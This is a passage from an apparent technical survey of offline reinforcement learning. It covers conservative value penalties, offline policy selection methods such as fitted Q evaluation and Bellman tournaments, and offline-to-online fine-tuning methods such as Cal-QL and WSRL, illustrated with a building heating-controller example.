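Without a penalty, the policy picks setting 9 because of one lucky morning and loses 3 euros a day. Raising κ above 2.5 makes it pick setting 5 instead. Above about 6.7, the policy switches to setting 3, which saves half as much. If savings vary between mornings with a standard deviation of 2, κ = 8 subtracts four standard errors from every average. The policy then rejects setting 5, a good action, only because the caretaker seldom used it.

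A penalty can also distort the ranking of actions that the log covers well. CQL can do this however large the log is, because it lowers the value of any action that the behavior policy takes less often than the target policy does. Suppose two actions have true values of 1.0 and 1.5, the behavior policy takes them 90% and 10% of the time, and the target policy takes each half the time. By the formula given earlier, CQL values them at 1.0 + 0.44α and 1.5 − 4α, so any α above 0.11 reverses their order.

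If the penalty or constraint is strong enough, the algorithm only copies the behavior policy. It then makes no use of the logged rewards, which does the most harm when the recorded behavior is poor, as SPIBB's results with weak baselines showed. In a comparison by Kim and Oh, CQL averaged 11.7 on eight robotic-hand datasets, the same as plain imitation, although equal scores do not prove that the policies behaved alike.

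### Milder and more selective penalties

Valuing an unrecorded action slightly below the best recorded one is enough to keep a policy from choosing it. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) built their method on this observation in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, with exact values and a known behavior policy, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the behavior policy. In 2024 they corrected an equation in the definition of their update, and they say the correction has little effect on the theory and none on the practical algorithm.

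The practical algorithm trains a network to imitate the behavior policy, samples N actions from it, and uses the highest of their values as the target for possibly unrecorded actions. If the imitation differs from the true behavior policy by at most ε in total variation, this target can exceed the best supported value by up to

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) r_max / (1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest possible reward. Lyu and colleagues conclude that erroneous overestimation will not occur, but with ε = 0.01, N = 10, γ = 0.95 and r_max = 1, the bound is 3.7, which is more than the policy can earn in three steps. Their exact rule also ignores counts. Setting 9 occurs once in the log, so the rule treats it as supported and leaves its estimate at 4.0.

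Other methods vary the penalty from state to state. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalizes values only where the log contains too few of the policy's actions, and its average estimate for the policy is still a lower bound if α is large enough. *ACL-QL* (2024) learns a separate weight for every state-action pair.

In Kim and Oh's multi-step version of CQL, conservative Peng's Q(λ), the Bellman target for step i of a recorded episode is

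Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ [ (1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, π) + λ Gᵢ₊₁ ]

where Q(sᵢ₊₁, π) is the estimated value of the target policy's action in the next state. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary one-step target. A larger λ gives more weight to what happened after the behavior policy's own next action. Without the penalty, repeated exact updates converge to the values of a mixture that follows the behavior policy with probability λ at each step and the target policy otherwise.

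CQL's penalty leaves the behavior policy's value unchanged, so it lowers the mixture's value by only 1 − λ times the usual amount per step. In the earlier two-action example, the mixture's value is 17.8α too low when λ = 0.5, half of CQL's 35.6α.

Kim and Oh proved that the mixture performs at least as well as the behavior policy. The simple form of the theorem leaves out sampling error. When the log is finite, α must be large enough to outweigh that error. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture, but their algorithm outputs the target policy alone.

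The table shows average D4RL scores from their comparison, which combines their own runs with scores from earlier papers.

| Method | Locomotion (15 datasets) | Robotic hand (8) | Mazes (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| Mildly conservative Q-learning | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| Exclusively penalized Q-learning | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| Conservative Peng's Q(λ) | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

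Milder caution helped most on poor data. On Hopper data from random behavior, mildly conservative Q-learning scored 31.8 and CQL 7.9, while on a mixture of half-trained and expert data they scored 111.2 and 105.6. But in the two largest mazes, mildly conservative Q-learning scored 2.5 and 7.5, while CQL scored about 15 in each. Conservative Peng's Q(λ) was less sensitive to α than CQL on the walking robot. Kim and Oh warn that multi-step targets can lower performance on low-quality data, where one-step updates may be better.

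### Symmetry and the size of the penalty

These methods aim for the least pessimism that still prevents overestimation. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount for generalizing to new situations.

The test problem is a two-jointed robot arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the center. Rotating the whole arrangement does not change the value of any action. A network learned to reproduce given pessimistic values at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and was then tested at other positions. The given values were either the same at all four positions (symmetric) or varied between them (asymmetric). The best possible return is about 1, and each figure averages 50 runs.

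| Largest underestimate | Test return, symmetric values | Test return, asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Weltevrede and colleagues also proved two theorems for infinitely wide networks. First, if the best action's value is far enough above those of the suboptimal actions, symmetric values lead to optimal behavior in new positions with high probability, however pessimistic they are. Second, in some problems, a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric value function is certain to generalize worse than a far more pessimistic symmetric one.

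The last column shows that the amount of pessimism still matters when the values are asymmetric, as they tend to be with real logs. Suppose two wings of the office building are mirror images, but the caretaker tried setting 5 only in the east wing. A penalty for sparse data then rules out setting 5 in the west wing, even though the east wing's records show that it works.

One remedy is to add a loss term that makes the policy choose the same action in equivalent situations. In a second experiment, IQL learned from data recorded at one shoulder position. With suboptimal data, its test return was 0.32 without use of the symmetry, 0.61 with rotated copies of the data added, and 0.85 with the extra loss term. With expert data, the figures were 0.49, 0.94 and 0.98. The operator has to know the symmetry in advance, and the evidence comes from one simulated task.

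### Turning values into a policy

Good value estimates are of little use if policy training uses little of the information in them. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained value functions separately from policies and varied the amount of data for each, in 15,488 runs across eight environments. They found that how the policy was extracted often mattered more than how the values were learned.

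Weighted imitation, the final step of IQL, was usually the weakest way to extract a policy from estimated values. Maximizing the estimated value directly with an imitation penalty, as in TD3+BC, did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. For a walking robot with exploratory data, policies extracted from IQL's values scored 99 with weighted imitation and 191 with direct maximization.

Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the exponential weights in weighted imitation. A record with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few records can dominate training and the policy overfits. Because every weight is positive, a flexible network that sees each state only once can also raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad. The policy then just imitates the data, and a smaller penalty on the values would not prevent this.

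The same study compared the policies' actions with an expert's on six tasks while training continued online. In many cases, the extra training reduced errors in the states the policy visited but not in the recorded states. The study therefore recommends collecting varied data even if the recorded actions are worse. In a real building, people would experience the effects of those actions during data collection.

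Choi and colleagues asked whether a policy should depart from the data in one large step or several small ones. They trained four TD3+BC policies in sequence, tying the first to the recorded actions and each later one to its predecessor. They kept the total strength of improvement, T, the same as for a single policy and assigned a quarter of it to each stage. The table gives average scores on nine locomotion datasets.

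| Total strength T | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The four-step version tolerated much weaker ties to the data, but the reason is unclear. In a control experiment, tying the later policies to the first one instead of their predecessors raised the average score by 0.73 points, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Another possible reason is that only the first policy, which stays closest to the data, supplies actions for the Bellman targets, so the value estimates may benefit from caution while the deployed policy moves further from the data. Choi and colleagues did not establish that the estimates were more accurate. With IQL's values and weighted imitation, more steps made some policies collapse on expert data where a single step had worked well.

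### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested three standard offline methods and an imitation method on almost unlimited data. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated tasks, including moving eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They checked that the same kind of data was enough to solve versions with fewer objects. The methods often stopped improving far below a 100% success rate. All four failed completely on the cubes, and networks up to 35 times as large did not solve the problem.

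A simpler experiment isolated the cause. In a "combination lock", the right action in each state moves the learner one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered both actions in every state, so the learner needed no pessimism. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary one-step Q-learning still got worse faster than a version that added up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. On the longest lock, an error can pass through 4,096 successive estimates with one-step updates, but only 64 with 64-step updates.

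Longer targets also improved results on many of the large tasks. Park and colleagues tested SHARSA, which combines longer targets with a two-level policy, where one level picks an intermediate goal and the other picks the actions to reach it. It was the only method with meaningful results on all four tasks, though it did not fully solve all of them.

These methods generally assume that short stretches of recorded behavior are nearly optimal. If the caretaker preheats the building well and then opens all the windows, a long target that spans both actions counts the cold rooms against the preheating. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make the optimal policy impossible to identify.

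### Learning without explicit conservatism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) replace the penalty with a policy that adapts after deployment. They train it to maximize its average return over many models that fit the logged data, instead of its return in the worst one. The policy can use the history of the episode to infer which model best describes the real system.

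Suppose a policy must make 100 choices between two arms, A and B, and the log contains only arm A, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always picks A and earns 50 on average. An adaptive policy could instead try B ten times and then keep whichever arm looks better. If B pays 1 with probability 0.9, the adaptive policy earns about 90. If that probability is 0.1, it earns about 46, which is about 4 less than always picking A.

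For larger problems, their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and simulates each episode in one of them. Without a penalty, inflated value estimates are a risk again, so NEUBAY uses long simulations to reduce their influence. After H simulated steps, the value estimate at the end counts only γ^H as much as an immediate reward. At γ = 0.99, that is 95% after five steps and 8% after 256. NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log, but unlike MOReL, it still adds an estimate of future value at that point.

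NEUBAY set new highs on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Its averages were lower than those of the best conservative methods: 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, and 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method in the mazes. Ni and colleagues grouped the datasets by quality and coverage:

| Data | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 datasets |
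| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

Two of NEUBAY's settings were chosen for each dataset by testing policies in the real simulator, as is common for the methods it was compared with. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on Hopper data from a half-trained policy from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties substantially hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets.

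The main reply to this case is that average scores do not measure the bad runs that conservatism is meant to prevent. On half-trained data for the two-legged walker, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 and the previous best method 95.5, but their standard deviations were 23.0 and 0.4. If the scores followed normal distributions, the worst 1% of runs would average about 45 for NEUBAY and 94 for the other method. Six runs are too few to check these estimates, and because they all used the same log, they leave out the risk of unlucky data that Laroche and colleagues measured. The averages published for most conservative methods do not measure bad runs either, so they do not prove that those methods are safer.

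Adaptation also means trying doubtful actions on the real system. In a bandit problem, a bad action only loses one reward, but a bad burner setting might break the boiler. In *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, Ni accepts that conservatism is appropriate when a policy is deployed without further learning, and that trying unseen actions can be unacceptable in healthcare or finance. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties. In their tests, a moderate penalty left NEUBAY's average on D4RL locomotion almost unchanged, at 80.4, but in the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

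## Choosing and tuning a policy without deploying it

Every method described so far leaves some settings to the user. SPIBB needs a threshold N∧, CQL needs a penalty weight α, and any neural network needs a size, a learning rate and a stopping time. Each combination of settings gives a different policy, so the user has to pick one from a set of candidates. Researchers call this task offline policy selection.

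In supervised learning, developers compare models by their errors on held-out examples with known answers. A log has no such answers for a new policy, because nobody has recorded its returns. In several studies described earlier, researchers chose settings by running the candidates in the simulator, which is impossible for a real building or for sepsis treatments learned from hospital records.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

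Suppose 20 candidate policies are equally good, and the operator's estimate of each has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87σ above the true value, which is the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies. With 256 candidates, the average overestimate is about 2.8σ.

Selection still helps if the candidates differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of σ, the candidate with the highest estimate out of 20 appears 2.64σ better than the average candidate and is actually 1.32σ better.

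Picking the policy with the highest estimate works worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten cautious candidates each have a true value of 1 and ten bolder ones a true value of 0.5, and their estimates have normal noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 respectively. The highest estimate averages 1.15 among the cautious candidates and 2.04 among the bold ones, so the operator will usually pick a bold one. Policies that differ most from the logged behavior tend to have the noisiest estimates.

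The score that takes the least computation is the value estimate that the training algorithm has already produced. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which learned when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, ranked its candidates this way. The score works poorly for choosing settings that change the estimates. In the earlier two-action example, CQL lowered a state's value by 1.78α, so the highest estimate would tend to come from the smallest α, which is the least cautious setting.

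### Fitted Q evaluation

A more careful approach estimates each candidate's value again after training. Fitted Q evaluation, or FQE, does this in five steps:

1. Fix the candidate policy π and start with any value function Q.
2. For each logged transition (s, a, r, s′), compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).
3. Fit a new Q to these targets, usually with a neural network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
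5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the recorded starting states s₀.

FQE's targets contain no maximum, so its updates do not select for overestimated values, but extrapolation error can still occur if π takes actions that are missing from the log. If π learned to favor actions whose values one network overestimated, a second network trained on the same log may overestimate them too. The theoretical guarantees for FQE require a suitable class of value functions and data that cover every candidate policy.

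Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested FQE on ten simulated control tasks, some of which required controlling a humanoid body from camera images alone. For each task they trained 256 policies with different settings and ran each one for 100 episodes to measure its true value. A quarter of the policies came from plain imitation, half from CRR (a form of weighted imitation), and a quarter from D4PG, which maximizes estimated value without keeping the policy close to the data.

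The value estimates from training were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimates but were actually the worst. FQE reduced the overestimation considerably, though its estimates for D4PG on those tasks were still too high. It worked best on policies that stayed close to the data. The rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and CRR, but low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

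Results on Atari games were less encouraging. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained 90 CQL policies with different values of α and training times, and evaluated them with FQE on five datasets. The estimates were of little use for ranking the policies in either of the two games for which they show results.

FQE also has its own settings, including network size and learning rate. Paine and colleagues used one default configuration and examined only the number of training steps, to which FQE was fairly insensitive. They left how to choose the other settings as an open problem.

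### Importance-sampling scores and the DOPE benchmark

Importance sampling avoids fitted value functions, but its noise grows rapidly with episode length. In the earlier ten-step example, 10,000 trajectories gave a standard error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 20 candidates each had that standard error and a true value of 1, the highest estimate would be about 1.6. Capping the weights reduces the noise but introduces bias and another setting to choose.

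*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) introduced DOPE, a standard set of logs and target policies for comparing evaluation methods. It scores each method by absolute error, rank correlation, and regret, or how far the best of the method's top k policies falls short of the best candidate. DOPE's importance-sampling scores depend on estimated action probabilities. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that the true probabilities give more accurate results.

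### Why the Bellman error misleads

The correct value function of a policy satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so an operator might choose the candidate value function that violates it least. The Bellman error is the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and the expected value of r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). The obvious estimate uses the one recorded next state and is called the squared temporal-difference (TD) error. It includes the next-state noise that Xie and colleagues' algorithm corrects for:

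squared TD error = Bellman error + average variance of r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The extra term depends on Q and can reverse a ranking. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to a warm room, which yields a reward of 10, or a cold room, which yields 0. There is no other reward and no discounting. The errors below are totals for an average episode.

| | Correct values | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|
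| Starting state | 5 | 6 |
| Warm room | 10 | 8 |
| Cold room | 0 | 3 |
| Bellman error | 0 | 6.75 |
| Squared TD error | 25 | 13 |

The wrong function scores better because it understates the difference between the rooms, which makes the next state look more predictable. An unbiased estimate of the Bellman error would need two independent next states from the same state and action. Without them, an analyst can fit another function to predict the average target, but this adds more settings to choose. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues choose those settings by cross-validation, which is possible because the log contains the quantities that the fitted function predicts.

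Even when computed exactly, the Bellman error measures how accurate the value function is, not how good the policy is. A terrible policy with perfectly estimated values has a Bellman error of zero. Paine and colleagues found that the average TD error ranked policies poorly.

### Comparing value functions in pairs

*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) turned a theoretical method called BVFT (batch value-function tournament) into a practical one. To compare candidates Q₁ and Q₂, BVFT puts two logged state-action pairs in the same group if Q₁ gives them nearly the same value and Q₂ does too. Within each group, it averages the targets r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) and measures how far Q₁ is from that average. It repeats this with every other candidate in place of Q₂. Q₁'s score is the largest distance it gets, and BVFT selects the candidate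 with the lowest score.

Averaging removes the noise that distorted the squared TD error. In the example, all records of the starting state fall into one group. Under the correct values, their average target is 5, which equals the value of the starting state.

The method assumes that at least one candidate is close to the optimal value function and that the data cover all states and actions. It also needs a rounding level, which sets how close two values must be to count as the same. If the rounding is too fine, every record forms its own group and the score becomes the squared TD error again. Zhang and Jiang try several levels and keep the one with the smallest loss.

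On five Atari games, BVFT with 50,000 transitions ranked policies about as well as FQE with a million. It also avoided the severe failures that occasionally occurred when policies were ranked by average estimated value. But on simulated robots with continuous actions, no version of BVFT consistently beat a random ranking, because the value functions from training were too inaccurate. Zhang and Jiang therefore ran FQE with several settings on every policy and used a version of BVFT to choose among the results. This matched or beat the best single FQE setting, but each FQE run used a million transitions. They left a pessimistic version for poorly covered data to future work.

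### Newer ways to choose an evaluator

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the grouping with a weighted average. Their LSTD-Tournament scores candidate Qᵢ by the largest absolute value, over all candidates Qₖ, of

average of Qₖ(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))]

Positive and negative noise cancel before squaring, so the correct function scores zero when there is enough data. In theory, LSTD-Tournament needs four times as much data to halve its error, while BVFT needs 16 times as much.

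They also proposed a new protocol for testing methods that choose among candidate value functions. Earlier experiments produced the candidates with FQE, which can be unstable and gives researchers little control over their quality. The new protocol creates variants of a simulator, here Hopper with 15 levels of gravity or noise, and treats one as the real environment. Running the target policy in each variant gives candidate values without any training. With 3,200 logged transitions, LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method, while BVFT mostly gave the same results as the squared TD error. Most methods became less accurate as the data covered less of the target policy's behavior.

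van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the difference Qᵢ − Qₖ as the weight and subtract a penalty that limits the influence of poor comparison functions. In the two-room example, weighting the wrong function's errors by its own values gives −0.5, because the errors in the two rooms largely cancel. Weighting them by its difference from the correct function gives 7, because every term is then positive.

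The table shows average errors in the estimated policy value. The Hopper columns are in units of return, and the DOPE column is a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies in each environment.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, two versions | 2.46 and 3.09 | 6.50 and 8.04 | 0.587 and 0.597 |
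| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The DOPE column covers 220 combinations of environment, dataset and target policy, with 60 FQE estimates to choose from in each. An error of about 0.6 is very large, because someone who knew the range and guessed its midpoint for every policy would never be off by more than 0.5. Part of this error may come from FQE itself, since a selection method cannot do better than its best candidate.

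### When selection is as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's value. They showed how to turn any selection method into an evaluation method. To estimate the value of a policy π, we add a new first decision to the problem, where one action ends the episode with a known reward r and the other starts the original problem and follows π. We then use the selection method to choose between the two actions. If it selects π, we raise r and run it again, and otherwise we lower r. Each run halves the range in which π's value can lie, so a few runs are enough to estimate it.

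A selection method that always worked with little data would therefore also make it possible to evaluate any policy with little data, which earlier results rule out. With A actions and H steps, some problems require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best candidate. For ten burner settings and 24 hourly decisions, A^(H−1) is 10²³.

This is a worst case, and selection can be trivial when all candidates are equally good. If evaluation is feasible for every candidate, so is selection, and the data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The main difficulty is then evaluating each candidate.

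### A small online test budget

An operator who can run a few real trials can use the log to rule out some policies and then test the rest. Jackson and colleagues designed their evaluation protocol for this case. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range and recorded many test episodes of each. They then simulated an operator with eight of these policies and a limited number of episodes, and repeated the simulation 500 times. A bandit algorithm chose which policy to test next, favoring those with high average returns or few tests so far. The resulting curve shows the true value of the policy that looks best after each number of tests.

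More testing sometimes made the choice worse at first. On one Hopper dataset, some policies had lower average returns than steadier ones but higher returns in their best episodes, so a single lucky episode could make them look better. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies, and their effect grew with the number of candidates.

For the heating controller, testing eight candidates for ten days each would take 80 winter days. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the candidates are equally good, the one with the highest average return would appear about 0.45 better than it is. The tenants would also live with every bad candidate for ten days. A budget that counts episodes does not measure this harm, so the operator may need to screen the candidates for safety before any trial.

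The trials can also supply training data. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides one interaction budget between comparing policies and improving them.

### What undisclosed tuning does to published scores

Many papers report the score of the best settings without saying how many test episodes it took to find them. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give CQL as an example. Its developers started from online algorithms that others had already tuned for the same environments, then chose the learning rate by running the trained policies.

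Such tuning favors methods with more settings to try. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the measured score of each setting has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one team reports the best of 20 settings and the other reports the best of two, the first team's method will appear about 3.9 points better. Averaging over many datasets does not remove this advantage if the teams tune separately for each dataset.

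*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tuned its offline experiments separately for each environment, as was done for the method it compared against, then repeated them with 20 new random seeds. The new scores are fair estimates for the chosen settings, but choosing them required access to the environment. An operator with only a log should expect a lower score. Jackson and colleagues argue that using a different range of settings for each task amounts to proposing a different method for each task. They also cite an earlier comparison in which Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov counted online evaluations and concluded that plain imitation outperformed the offline methods they tested.

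### Certifying the chosen policy

The held-out test described earlier can still certify the final policy when the selection method is unreliable. The operator splits the log into three sets of whole episodes, then trains the candidates on the first, chooses one using the second and tests it on the third. The number of candidates does not affect the test's validity, because the third set plays no part in the choice. The test does need a valid lower confidence bound, which an FQE estimate does not provide.

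Splitting the data widens the margin. In the earlier example of a small policy change over ten steps, 10,000 test trajectories gave a Hoeffding margin of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the operator uses half of those trajectories for training, a quarter for selection and a quarter for the test, the margin grows to about 0.06. The chosen policy's estimated return must then exceed the baseline's by at least that much.

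Alternatively, the operator can skip the selection set, test all 20 candidates on the remaining half of the log, and deploy any policy that passes. The 5% error rate is divided among the tests, as in the insulin study. Each test's stricter error rate of 0.25% requires twice as many trajectories for the same margin, so the margin is again about 0.06. This option works better when the selection score is unreliable, because a good candidate doesn't need the highest selection score to be tested.

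With the three-way split, the operator gets only one attempt. If the chosen policy fails, the operator can test the runner-up on the same episodes only if they divided the error rate between the two tests in advance. Otherwise, a second attempt requires new data.

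## Moving from recorded data to careful online learning

An operator can let a policy learned from a log keep learning from its own experience after deployment. This is called online fine-tuning, and it lets the policy try actions that the caretaker never used. But the policy's performance often gets worse before it improves, leaving tenants with cold rooms in the meantime.

### Why performance drops at the start

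Suppose the heating controller has learned from offline training to use setting 5 on cold mornings. The true value of this action is 10, but a conservative method such as CQL estimates it at 2. This does no harm while the policy stays fixed, because the estimates for all other settings are even lower. Once online training starts, the controller explores by trying setting 7, whose true value is 5. The new data raise the estimate for setting 7 toward 5, and once it passes 2, the policy switches to that setting. The controller then gets a value of 5 instead of 10 on every cold morning until enough new data have corrected the estimate for setting 5.

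*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a simulated robot that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Policies pretrained with CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC all reached about half the maximum return. In online training, the last three improved slowly, while CQL's performance fell and took a long time to return to its starting level. It recovered while its value estimates were rising to the true range.

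A second cause is the shift from the recorded data to the new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, fine-tuned CQL and IQL policies on a simulated kitchen task without the recorded data. Success rates fell to almost zero and never recovered. The value networks fitted the new data well, but their errors on the recorded data grew rapidly. The paper uses "unlearning" for a drop from which the policy may recover, and "forgetting" for damage that makes recovery nearly impossible.

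Low estimates also spread through Bellman updates. If the controller earns 0.5 per step and γ is 0.95, every state is worth 10. When the controller reaches an unfamiliar state with an estimated value of 2, the target for the state before it is 0.5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4, even if the estimate for that earlier state was correctly 10. If the program also keeps applying CQL's penalty, the values of untried actions fall further. Zhou, Peng and colleagues call this a downward spiral.

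Pessimistic values do not explain every drop in performance during fine-tuning. IQL does not push down the values of unrecorded actions, yet *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with IQL lowered performance in most of its simulated robot tasks, contrary to earlier studies. On Hopper, performance fell sharply, then recovered, and was above its starting level after a million steps.

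### Calibrated Q-learning

Switching off the penalty when online training starts does not solve the problem. When Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then continued with an ordinary online algorithm on old and new data, the average score over 11 tasks fell from 42 to 29. Their method, Cal-QL, instead changes the pretraining so that the values are on a realistic scale.

Cal-QL compares the estimates with the value V^μ(s) of a reference policy μ, usually the behavior policy. The estimates are calibrated if the learned policy's estimated value is at least V^μ(s) in every recorded state. To achieve this, Cal-QL changes one term of the CQL penalty, which becomes

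α ( E[ max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) ] with a from π − E[Q(s, a)] with a from the log )

When Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) no longer depends on Q, so the penalty stops pushing Q(s, a) down. The program can estimate V^μ(s) without bootstrapping by using the total reward that followed each recorded state.

If the caretaker's policy is worth 6 on a cold morning, the estimate for setting 5 stays at 6 or above, so setting 7, which is worth 5, cannot overtake it. An action worth 8 still could, and the controller would lose 2 by choosing it. Calibration protects only against actions worse than the reference policy.

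We can see what this achieves by splitting the shortfall of the policy πₖ in training round k into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^πₖ(s₀) = [ V*(s₀) − max Qₖ(s₀, a) ] + [ max Qₖ(s₀, a) − V^πₖ(s₀) ]

Calibration limits the first part to V* − V^μ. If the estimates are also lower bounds on the policy's true value, the second part is at most zero. A policy that met both conditions in every round would never perform worse than the reference policy. Neural networks meet these conditions only approximately, and new data can produce overestimates. Nakamoto and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall over K rounds therefore includes an extra term that grows with √K.

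The table shows scores out of 100 before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 13 → 34 | 57 → 50 | 22 → 68 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 79 → 99 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 65 → 98 | 70 → 92 | 75 → 98 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 |

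The final score does not show performance during fine-tuning, so Nakamoto and colleagues also measured the average shortfall from the best possible score over that period, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall was 0.22 for Cal-QL, 0.38 for IQL and 0.41 for CQL.

Cal-QL reduces the initial drop, mainly when the logged data is narrow. With data from a scripted controller that always followed the same route through a maze, CQL's performance fell and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not fall. With varied data, CQL's values were already high enough, and the two methods behaved alike. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, however, Cal-QL finished below IQL in all the simulated robot tasks.

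### Old data, new data and a warm-up period

Most fine-tuning methods keep training on the old data alongside the new. Zhou, Peng and colleagues varied the share of old data in each training batch between 0 and 25%. As they reduced this share, the learned values diverged more and performance fell further. Balanced replay refines the mix by favoring old records that resemble the current policy's behavior.

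Old data reduce the initial drop in performance but can slow later progress. RLPD, an online method that starts with an untrained policy and learns from both the log and new experience, overtook a pretrained Cal-QL policy in three environments. Zhou, Peng and colleagues conclude that existing methods make poor use of pretraining. In Nakamoto and colleagues' comparison, where both methods made 20 updates per step, Cal-QL generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance and lost less reward during training. RLPD has no pretrained policy to degrade, but its first policy acts more or less at random, which is worse for the tenants than a temporary drop from a good policy.

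WSRL, a method from Zhou, Peng and colleagues, discards the recorded data after pretraining. It starts with a warm-up of 5,000 online steps, in which it runs the offline policy unchanged and records the results. It then trains on these and later records with an ordinary online algorithm, without pessimism, using ten value networks and four updates per step. The warm-up records give the value networks data on the rewards the offline policy actually gets online.

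Performance stays at the offline policy's level during the warm-up, which would last about seven months for the heating controller, but it can still fall afterward. Zhou, Peng and colleagues say that some drop may be unavoidable, for instance when a small change in an action determines whether it succeeds or fails. WSRL is therefore meant to prevent forgetting and speed up recovery, but it doesn't guarantee that performance won't drop. It learned much faster than earlier methods that also discarded the log.

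Methods that keep a policy close to recorded actions need a different precaution. Once training no longer uses the log, their imitation step learns only from the policy's own narrow, recent experience. The policy's actions become less varied, so the new data do too, and the next round of imitation narrows the policy further. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) stopped this cycle by freezing the imitation model after pretraining, which substantially improved fine-tuning for three algorithms across seven groups of tasks from OGBench.

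*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* sorts problems by whether the pretrained policy performs better than, about as well as, or worse than the behavior in the dataset. This comparison determines which of the two to protect during online learning. It makes sense to warm up with the pretrained policy if it is better, and to replay the dataset if the behavior recorded there is better. Pretraining a value function may not be necessary. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) examines this question and describes alternatives that start from a pretrained policy alone, such as leaving it fixed and training a second policy to correct its actions.

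### A budget for exploration

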